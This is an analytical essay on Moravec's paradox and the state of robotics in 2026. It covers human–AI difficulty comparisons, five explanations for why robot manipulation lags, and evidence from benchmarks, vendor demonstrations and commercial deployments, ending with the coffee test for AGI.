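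*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a set of puzzles for testing AI reasoning, includes only puzzles that at least two ordinary members of the public had solved. This is sensible if the aim is to compare machines with ordinary people, but it leaves out the tasks that everyone fails, so the results cannot show how often the same tasks are hard for both people and machines.

A defender of Moravec can accept all this and keep the 1988 sentence, because it compared particular abilities, not all tasks. Computers did play good checkers before any robot walked like a toddler. The selection argument removes only the general rule and any forecast based on how hard a task feels. In the first set of 100 tasks, a task hard for people has a 50% chance of being easy for AI. Among the 50 interesting tasks the chance is 100%, so a forecaster who learned the rule from those would be badly overconfident.

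Narayanan also doubts the story about evolution. Moravec's example of successful machine reasoning was STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned tasks such as stacking blocks. Such programs work in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess, and break down elsewhere. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. Moravec had conceded part of this in the same 1988 passage, where he called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

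Narayanan's best historical evidence against the paradox is computer vision. People used it as a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition. Sight is among the oldest abilities that Moravec discussed, so if evolutionary age determined how hard an ability is to automate, vision should have been among the last that machines acquired. Narayanan adds that researchers had established most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

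But the case partly supports Moravec. Narayanan says the breakthrough had to wait until researchers began using graphics chips for AI, so the field had lacked computing power, as Moravec had been saying since the 1970s. He was wrong about the method, though, and in 1991 listed neural networks among the fads that produced neat demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Machines also did not master all of vision in 2012, since GPT-5 still lost most of the vision marks in 2025.

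### Studies that rate difficulty for both

A few researchers have measured difficulty for people and machines on the same tasks, though none sampled widely enough to settle the question. The clearest comparison is in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 puzzles to people recruited online and to three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were twenty puzzles of each of five types: making 24 from four numbers, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a chessboard, Minesweeper and sudoku. The researchers measured difficulty for people by the time taken to reach a correct answer, and for models by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in reasoning.

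Within each type of puzzle, the ones that took people longer usually took the models more reasoning too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, mainly because the number puzzles were the slowest type for people but needed the least reasoning from every model, while mazes needed the most reasoning from the models. The result depends on the choice of tasks, as Narayanan said it would, because a study with only mazes would have refuted the paradox and one that compared mazes with arithmetic would have confirmed it.

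Wang and colleagues chose puzzles that both people and models could solve reliably, so all 100 fall in the "easy for both" group, and the study measures differences in difficulty within that group. Response time and token counts are also different measures, and none of the puzzles involves moving anything.

Other studies find weak agreement or none. In *The New York Times*'s Spelling Bee, players form words from a small set of letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models with about 10,000 human players per puzzle. The models were somewhat more likely to miss words that people found harder, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines many studies of AI grading of pupils' short answers and finds no reliable link between how far human graders agree on a question and how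 well models grade it. But graders may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, so their disagreement is a doubtful measure of difficulty.

*CogToM* (2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. On most of its tasks, models were right about as often as two human experts agreed with each other. But in one cluster, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged only 30% to 80%. The researchers call this an instance of Moravec's paradox. If they are right, the paradox is not a split between mental and physical abilities, because these question-and-answer tasks don't require a body.

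Nobody seems to have done the most important study, one that includes physical tasks in the sample. It would need fair ratings of how hard the tasks are for people. Adults find it easy to pour water partly because they have practised for decades, so a better measure might be how long a beginner takes to learn the task with an unfamiliar tool. *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks that require improvisation, comes close to supplying such ratings. Three people tried 60 randomly chosen tasks by controlling the simulated robot themselves, with two minutes for each attempt, and recorded how many attempts they needed. They solved all 60. Researchers could begin to test the paradox by comparing those counts with the success rates of robot policies on the same tasks, and doing the same for a sample of office tasks.

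### Why robots lag: five explanations

Even if Moravec's paradox is unproven as a general rule, machines reason better than they handle objects, and people explain this gap in different ways.

Erdil revises Moravec's evolutionary argument. He argues that an ability is hard for machines to match only if it is old and doing it better greatly helped animals leave descendants. Sight and movement meet both conditions, while reasoning is too new. Age alone is not enough, he says, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far better than people do. Communication fails the second condition because being better at it brought little advantage to an animal whose neighbours were bad at it.

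Erdil also revises Moravec's claim that evolution stored a billion years of experience of the world in the brain. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the brain's connections would take about 100 million megabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify an adult brain's connections. Evolution must have supplied a good design and a good way of learning, and each person learns the rest. Foals walk within hours of birth, so animals can inherit some motor skill directly, but Erdil's figures make it unlikely that people inherit most of theirs.

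Erdil argues that a task looks hard to us when the best people are far better at it than typical people, and that abilities refined by evolution vary little from person to person. He infers that, for the same amount of training, AI should master tasks with a larger gap sooner. Skilled physical work fits this rule poorly. The gap between an ordinary violinist and a great one is huge, and perhaps the gap between surgeons is too, yet Erdil expects surgery to resist automation. He offers the gap as only one signal among many and calls his account speculative.

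Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's ideas into ratings of about 19,000 work tasks from the O*NET database. An AI model scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill people cannot put into words, and how far the brain's methods surpass those of machines. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The index does not test the paradox, because its ratings assume the theory and do not measure what AI can do. The ratings correlate at 0.72 with an earlier set, but that set also relied on the judgement of people and AI models, so the correlation mostly shows that similar judges agree.

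Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that people have never posted instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because they know how to do it but can't explain it. A model trained on the web therefore doesn't learn such movements. On this view, AI learned to see early because the web is full of photographs, and it will learn to handle objects once robots have recorded enough examples.

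The company tested its claim on everyday challenges, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out, that the roboticist Benjie Holson had published in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Its engineers took a model already trained on many kinds of robot movement and trained it further on each task, usually with under nine hours of data. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average. A model trained on pictures and text but not on robot movement never succeeded, even after the same further training. These figures, which come from the company itself, support the view that robot data matters a great deal, though Erdil could reply that a learner with worse algorithms will need more data than a person does.

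Holson had expected his challenges to last for years, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Anyone who had used Moravec's paradox to predict a long wait would have been wrong about those tasks. Holson had warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that current techniques will work for everything because they work for folding laundry, which happens to suit them.

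The consequences of errors may explain part of the gap. A language model can discard a bad proof and try again, but a robot cannot undo dropping a jar. Suppose making a sandwich takes 50 movements, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and it cannot recover from a mistake. It finishes only about 60% of its sandwiches (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). Mistakes also make practice slow and expensive. If this is the main cause, robots should succeed sooner at tasks they can retry, as with socks, and later at tasks where they can hurt someone, such as dressing a patient. Computer work in which mistakes have serious consequences should lag as well. The 52% success rate fits this explanation, since it is good enough for a demonstration but not for regular housework. Driving fits too. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and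 he considers such cars already much safer than human drivers, so the consequences of errors may have delayed their use for longer than they delayed the ability.

Others point to the complexity of the physical world. A chess position fits in 32 bytes, with four bits for each of the 64 squares. A sink full of dishes has no such short description, because the water, the grease and the angle of each plate all affect what happens next. If they are right, the difficulty of a task for machines depends on whether the situation is open or closed, not on whether the task is mental or physical. This fits the record of factory arms that repeat one movement in a fixed place, which have been reliable for decades. Conversation is harder to explain this way, since it is as open as anything people do and machines now manage it well. Perhaps text is easier than it looks because the people who wrote it had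 already reduced the world to words.

Finally, the robots' bodies may explain some of the failures, but hardware is probably not the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the hardest laundry task, turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Its robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. In the PhAIL trials, however, the people who operated the robot arm were slow but moved every item, which the best policy did not do.

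| Explanation | What it predicts | How recent evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution refined old abilities | Reasoning falls first, and sight and movement last | Mathematics is ahead of handling objects, but object recognition fell early |
| Robot data is scarce | Progress follows the supply of recordings | A model trained on robot movement learned new tasks in hours of data, and one without it failed |
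| Errors are costly | Robots succeed first where they can try again | Average success of 52% in demonstrations |
| The physical world is rich | Closed tasks are easy and open ones hard, whether mental or physical | Factory arms fit, but fluent conversation does not fit well |
| Robot bodies are poor | People controlling the same robots fail too | True of a few tasks and of speed, but not of most failures |

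These explanations are compatible, and several make the same forecast. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and plumbing and car repair late. He looks right so far about mathematics, since Wang and colleagues cite recent AI solutions to long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human mathematicians. But mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms and also has plentiful text, exact rules and mistakes that do little harm, so its early automation does not favour the evolutionary explanation over the others. Physical skills with plenty of recordings are more informative. If robots master those quickly while skills that evolved equally long ago but have little data stay difficult, a shortage of data is the better explanation.

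The difference matters for planning, because a shortage of data can end within a few years if companies put enough robots to work, whereas a deep advantage in the brain's way of learning might last much longer. Narayanan warns that the paradox has given people false comfort about robotics, which could improve suddenly, as computer vision did.

### From "hard" to "must count"

Even if the paradox were proven, and handling objects were the hardest thing that people do easily, its difficulty would not be a reason to include it in the definition of AGI. Following a scent trail as well as a bloodhound is also very hard to build into a machine, and no one proposes requiring it for AGI. The difference is that people can handle objects but cannot track like bloodhounds. A supporter of physical tests who cites the paradox is therefore relying on the premise that AGI should match everything people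 can do, and that premise would apply equally if handling objects were easy for machines.

Moravec's own figures suggest a different premise, that the more computing an ability takes the brain, the larger its share of intelligence. In 1991 he wrote that imitating rational thought had dealt with about a millionth of the problem. By that measure, a system that only reasons has hardly started. But the retina's detection of edges would also be a far greater intellectual feat than proving a theorem, and few people use the word "intelligence" that way.

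The tasks that are hardest for machines also change over time. Someone who based a definition of AGI on those tasks in 2010 would have listed recognising a cat near the top, and would have had to remove it a few years later.

The opposite argument, that physical skill should be excluded because it lags, also needs a further premise. Morris and colleagues mention the lag but don't supply one. One possible premise is that the term should mark a milestone machines can reach fairly soon. Another is that the term is meant to warn governments about machines that can do research, which could arrive years before capable household robots. If so, it makes sense not to wait for the robots. But this reason applies only to that use of the term, and doesn't help a health minister who wants to know when machines could staff a care home.

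People who accept the paradox draw incompatible conclusions from it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) disputes the argument that machines need bodies to acquire physical intuition. It holds that something could be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world, and that a machine could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the paradox to argue against the idea of general intelligence. It argues that evolution specialised people in the skills they needed to survive, so we find walking easy and chess difficult, and that we call ourselves general only because we define generality by what we can do. On this view, adding coffee-making to a test for AGI would tie the test more closely to human skills without making it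 more general.

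## What robots can and cannot do in 2026

Adding a physical task to a test for AGI changes the result only while machines fail at that task. If a robot could already walk into a stranger's house and make coffee, for example, including that task would make no difference. How much people who count physical tasks disagree with people who don't therefore depends on what robots can do now, and the evidence on that is uneven.

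Evidence of what robots can do comes from company videos, researchers' trials, and the few firms that sell robot labour. A video proves that a robot did something once. As the blog Second Thoughts points out, it may show the only success in a hundred attempts, in a scene the company arranged to avoid trouble. Trials give a success rate, but only for the tasks and rooms the researchers chose. Paying customers notice failures, so a contract that lasts is good evidence of reliability, although companies sell robots for the jobs the robots do best and often keep people on call.

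### One network for seeing, reading and moving

Most leading robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the method to Google's RT-2 in 2023. Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, having it predict the numbers that described the gripper's next position and rotation at each moment. Because one network processes the words, images and movements, a robot can sometimes use what the network learned from the web to deal with an object that no demonstration included.

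The larger these models are, the more slowly they tend to run. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch a sliding plate. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and computes a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. But small models have less general knowledge than the largest language models and are worse at planning long tasks and coping with new surroundings.

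Companies differ mainly in where they get their recordings. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model partly on data from about 104 homes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that π0.5 tidied rooms and made beds in homes outside that set. It did nearly as well there as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. Physical Intelligence says that a later model, π0.6, folded 50 items it had never seen, in a home that was new to it.

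Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models, in July 2026. According to *Weekly Dose of Optimism #204* (McCormick, 2026), one turns pictures and instructions into movement, another plans longer tasks and coordinates several robots, and a smaller one runs on the robot itself. The smaller model can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The movement model can make a humanoid walk, crouch and reach in cluttered places, and can tie a knot or seal a plastic bag.

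The startup Genesis AI collects data from workers who wear gloves with sensors that record how they grasp and move things during ordinary tasks. It modeled its robot hand on a human one, so a person's recorded finger movements transfer directly to the matching robot fingers. It also uses footage from head-mounted cameras and internet videos of people at work. In May 2026 Genesis announced the resulting model, GENE-26.5, as the first to give robots human-level skill at handling objects. IBM's account of the launch describes videos of a robot cracking an egg, preparing smoothies, solving a Rubik's Cube in mid-air and doing a cooking task with more than 20 steps. The account does not give the number of attempts, so the claim of human-level skill rests on videos.

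Some companies do publish success rates. Rivière and Denain collected these, all of them from the developers' own tests:

| Robot and task | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 5 times slower than a person on simple items |
| Physical Intelligence, folding jeans and other harder items | 75% | At least 10 times slower on jeans |
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% of more than 850 | About 60% of a person's speed |
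| Figure, sorting parcels for an hour | About 95% | About 4 times slower |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes in an easy layout | 70% | About 4 times slower |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes in a messy layout | 40% | About 4 times slower |

Nobody intervened in the napkin run. The pattern is consistent with variety making tasks harder for robots, since napkins are all alike while shoes can lie at odd angles.

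### What independent trials found

Independent trials give much lower figures. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of two-armed robot to test ten robot policies on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger, hanging mugs and capping a pen. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task for training, and each policy then attempted every task ten times. Three evaluators scored each recorded attempt without knowing which policy had produced it. The benchmark takes no commercial money.

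The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. With that many trials, its true success rate probably lies between about 9% and 18%. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts and stood bottles upright in five of ten, but it never inserted the charger, hung the mugs or capped the pen. The weakest of the ten policies failed all 180 attempts. Expert operators who controlled the same arms succeeded every time. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so their results show what the arms can do when highly skilled people control them.

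The 52% that Physical Intelligence reported for its household challenges doesn't contradict this. Chen and colleagues provided about an hour of recordings per task, while the company usually used several hours, on robots its engineers knew well. The 12.8% is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know how a robot will do after brief training in a new workplace.

The RoboDojo group also tested 30 policies in simulation. On tasks designed to compare familiar and altered scenes, the policy that did best in the familiar scene scored 22 out of 100 there, but 1.6 when the researchers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects. Another policy, π0.5, fell from 21 to 6. Eight other tasks required skills from the training recordings but set goals that the recordings did not contain. Every policy succeeded in less than 2% of its attempts at these tasks, while expert operators succeeded in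 about 80%. These results count heavily against calling the policies general, because applying a known skill to a new goal is a large part of what people mean by the word.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities that Stanford University researchers built around chores people say they want robots to do. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, robots had to complete 50 long chores that combined moving around a house with two-handed work. The winning entry, a modified π0.5, scored about 26%. The scoring gives partial credit, for example for putting away two of four plates, so the winning entry finished less than 26% of the chores.

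A different approach did better when the tasks changed. *Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that a control program, which its developers improved through repeated trials, succeeded in 1,351 of 3,000 attempts (45%) on *LIBERO-PRO*, a simulated test that alters the objects, goals and positions in familiar tasks. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero. The program's developers ran the comparison themselves, and both models are older than π0.5, but the gap suggests that robots can do some of the altered tasks and that some policies fail them because they have memorised movements.

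Benchmarks have weaknesses too, because no list of test tasks can cover every condition a robot will face. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface its makers tried, but not on one thick, high-friction carpet. The score also depends on the mix of tasks, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon showed.

### A language model in control of a robot arm

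OpenAI did not design Astra to control robots. A few days after its release in September 2026, OpenAI robotics employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a robot arm, gave it brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and asked it to paint the bridge. The fifth version was very good. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra chose where to put the brush, then watched its progress through a camera. Much of the later coverage repeated the result, including an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times carried in December 2026. The result comes from an OpenAI employee's social media post, with no count of attempts, so it counts as a demonstration.

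The evaluation company Robocurve tested models on putting a block in a bowl. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% for Astra. Huxiu reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at this task, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Even with so few trials, the difference is clear, since the true success rate is probably above 75% for the block and below about 30% for the puzzle piece. An error of a few centimetres can still leave the block in the bowl, but it makes the puzzle piece miss its slot.

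Robocurve has a commercial interest in independent testing. *Robocurve*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, says that laboratories evaluate their robots in-house and that nobody knows how good anyone else's are. The criticism is fair despite that interest, and Robocurve at least includes failures in its numbers.

Language models were poor at controlling robots two months before Astra. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated and real robots, through either direct motor commands or higher-level instructions. Claude could write a program that walked a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. But on a well-known set of tasks for a robot arm, the best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, against 86% for a specialised policy.

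Astra then briefly took first place in RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of π0.5 and every other specialised policy. Its lead came mostly from tasks that need knowledge more than skilled movement, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It did badly at precise work like putting tubes in a rack, where the specialised policies were stronger. Astra might not have come first if the collection had included a few more precision tasks.

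Speed is Astra's other weakness. It pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is acceptable for arranging blocks but not for balancing. Astra usually specifies where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the angles of the joints. Huxiu reports that when someone had Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot, with 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds.

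Better software around the model can recover some of the lost time. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used about $164 of computing per attempt. With new controls that let it change its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of four minutes and used about $13 of computing per attempt. The computing still cost very roughly $190 an hour, and a child can do the same job in seconds.

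In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. The trouble was with the robot's fingers, and every time a model moved a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without gripping it. In a side experiment, seven models broke a dish even though they had information that it was fragile.

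These results weaken the assumption that a model without a robot should score zero for motor ability. An examiner who adds a motor domain to the AGI Score would first have to connect Astra to an arm, and would probably find that it is good at some coarse movements. The results also support the view that much physical skill lies in control rather than hardware, since the block task almost always failed before Astra took over and almost always succeeded afterward.

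Roboticists disagree about whether a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. One researcher told Understanding Robots that it might. Another thought that Astra was too slow and too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Meanwhile, specialised models are becoming more general. In August 2026 the companies Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could do a new task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's model had to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, and it removed the paper without being told to. Claude Opus 5 also managed that task by controlling a robot directly, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for Generalist's model.

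### What touch adds

A robot's hand and the objects it handles block the camera's view of the point of contact just when the robot needs to see it. As a gripper closes on a key, its fingers cover the key, and as the key enters the lock, the lock covers the tip. Some of the information a robot needs is not visible from any angle. A hard cup looks the same whether the fingers hold it gently or squeeze it almost hard enough to break it, and a cup about to slip looks like one held securely.

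The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts. Neuroscientists divide them into several types. Some respond to steady pressure and edges, which lets a person feel the teeth of a key. Others respond to light movement across the skin, such as a glass starting to slip, or to sideways pulls that stretch the skin. The most sensitive detect vibration, even through a tool, so a person can feel a screwdriver slip out of a screw. People tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second of a slip, usually before they notice it. A model that pauses for seconds between movements could not react that quickly, even with these sensors.

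Robot hands have improved more in movement than in feeling. According to the *Economist* article, the best now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Second Thoughts reports that some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 separate ways, compared with roughly two dozen for a human hand, but that none combines human flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability. Some companies have put thousands of touch sensors in a single fingertip, but none has made them survive heavy use. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti also told *The Economist* that robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones, which easily find a single grain of sand or notice a small difference in temperature.

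In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in the 1990s that intelligence develops through action, criticised the current generation of humanoid robots. Many companies hope to train these robots on video of people working. Brooks argued that robots will not learn dexterity this way, because video leaves out the forces and contact that guide a person's hands. He cited an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which someone with numb fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match. He also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text only after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture those signals in a useful form. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch, he wrote, so more video will not make up for the missing touch data.

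The best reply so far comes from robots that work without a sense of touch. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges, had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots had none and worked entirely from cameras. This counts against the view that every delicate task requires touch, but it is weaker evidence about Brooks's main target, learning from videos of people. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from recordings of people operating the same robots, which contained the exact movements of the gripper. A video of a cook's hands contains neither those movements nor the forces.

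The RoboDojo operators never touched the charger with their own fingers, but they inserted it with the robot arm every time. The π0.5 policy failed all ten attempts. Sight and experience were therefore enough for a person to do that task with that arm. If the same is true of other precise tasks, policies lack some of the skill needed to use the visual information they already have.

On the other side, a teleoperation study by Kota and colleagues found that a policy did much better when its human teachers could feel the contact. People who could feel what they were doing gave better demonstrations, so the policy benefited without needing touch of its own. This fits Brooks's view that touch shapes skilled movement, but it also shows that a robot can get some of the benefit from recordings of movement alone.

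A more direct experiment would train two policies on the same recordings from a robot hand with touch sensors, but hide the touch readings from one of them. Researchers would then compare the two on tasks where sight is enough, such as stacking bowls, and on tasks where it is not, such as finding a coin in a pocket or tightening a thread without stripping it. If Brooks is right, the gap on the second group should be large and should persist as the number of recordings grows. If it closed, that would favour his critics. The experiment would also have to vary the sensors, since a policy may gain little from touch readings that are noisy or that drift as the rubber wears.

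Genesis AI's gloves could be seen as a partial concession to Brooks, since the company does not rely on video alone. Like Physical Intelligence, it blames slow progress on a shortage of data, but some kinds of data are now accumulating quickly. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, describes a Chinese firm that has gathered more than a million hours of recordings since February and pays people about $12 an hour to do housework with its hand-held grippers. If Brooks is right, most of those hours will help robots learn to move objects, but very few will help them learn delicate handling.

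### Robots that customers pay for

The most reliable robots do simple work in places that companies have designed around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows and picks objects as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and requests human help in the rare cases it cannot handle. It works behind a barrier and stays almost in one place. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

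Outside the warehouse, robots' paid work is narrower or needs more human help. DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. In San Francisco, the startup Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour for a humanoid that cleans homes, but it also uses the visits to collect training data, so the price is weak evidence that the cleaning is profitable. Delivery robots and robot taxis are further ahead because steering around objects takes less precision than gripping them. A ten-centimetre error may not matter when a robot crosses a room, but it can make the robot knock over a glass it is reaching for.

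Humanoid robots get most of the attention but do little ordinary work. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the *Economist* article, entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Athletic performances are a poor guide to usefulness. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can rehearse a routine millions of times in simulation and perform it superbly, but fail when a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

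*The Economist* identifies reliability as the main obstacle. Making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot in a hotel kitchen, for example, might have to handle 300 cups a day.

| Success on each attempt | Average failures a day | Chance of a day with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
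| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A robot that handles about 40 cups an hour with a 95% success rate, which sounds impressive in a laboratory, would leave the kitchen staff with a dropped or misplaced cup about every half-hour of an eight-hour shift. Some failures matter more than others. A crooked napkin is harmless, but a robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame could start a fire.

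The machinery also has to last. The company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to withstand at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that figure in about a year and a half.

Prices are falling faster than reliability is rising. Righetti's first humanoid cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or roughly $23,000. Good hands remain expensive. At the Austin conference, the leading maker of dexterous hands was selling its best models for $50,000 each, as much as an entire cheaper robot. Laboratories that buy a $150 arm or a simple gripper are therefore testing a policy on equipment that would also limit what a person could do.

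A home robot can work slowly, and people will tolerate its failures more easily if the price is low. Rivière and Denain think many people would pay about $20,000 for one that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability. Handling new objects without retraining, such as saucepans the owner has just bought, is a harder requirement. ChinaTalk's reporters saw real gains in hardware, data and benchmark scores over the previous year but concluded that robots able to work without preparation for each task are still a long way off.

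### The coffee test

There is no public record of a robot passing the coffee test under the AGI roadmap group's 2009 rules. Robots have made coffee, as when Figure showed a humanoid putting a capsule into a machine and pressing the button in 2024. But the company had trained it on that machine in its own office, not in a stranger's home.

Rivière and Denain's review covers most parts of the coffee test, though it does not discuss the test itself. As of February 2026, no robot had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish, and none had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. Rivière and Denain place cooking simple meals at the earliest of their five stages of development.

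| Part of the test | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Come to the door and explain itself | Delivery robots reach customers' addresses, and language models hold conversations |
| Find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house | Robots navigate mapped hospitals and airports, but new buildings are largely untested |
| Find the cups and coffee | π0.5 puts things away in drawers and cabinets in homes it has not seen |
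| Work out an unfamiliar coffee machine | Robots have shown little use of appliances other than dishwashers, and new controls remain an open problem |
| Pour without spilling | A humanoid watered plants at about half a person's speed but spilled water on the floor |
| Do all of it without physical help | No single robot has combined the steps |

There is some evidence that robots can do several parts of the task, but the difficulty is getting one machine to do them in sequence. If a robot had a 90% chance of completing each of the six rows, and any failure ended the attempt, it would serve coffee in about 53% of homes. The real figure is probably far lower because the coffee machine would be unfamiliar. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks with new goals, policies succeeded less than 2% of the time.

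Astra makes the forecast less certain than it looked in February. Language models are good at problems such as working out which button starts an unfamiliar machine, noticing that the filter is missing and asking the householder where she keeps the sugar. A slow, careful robot that uses a large model to plan and a specialised policy to move its hands might soon pass the test in an easy kitchen, with a capsule machine and a clear worktop. The roadmap group's rules call for typical homes and incomplete equipment, which would be much harder.
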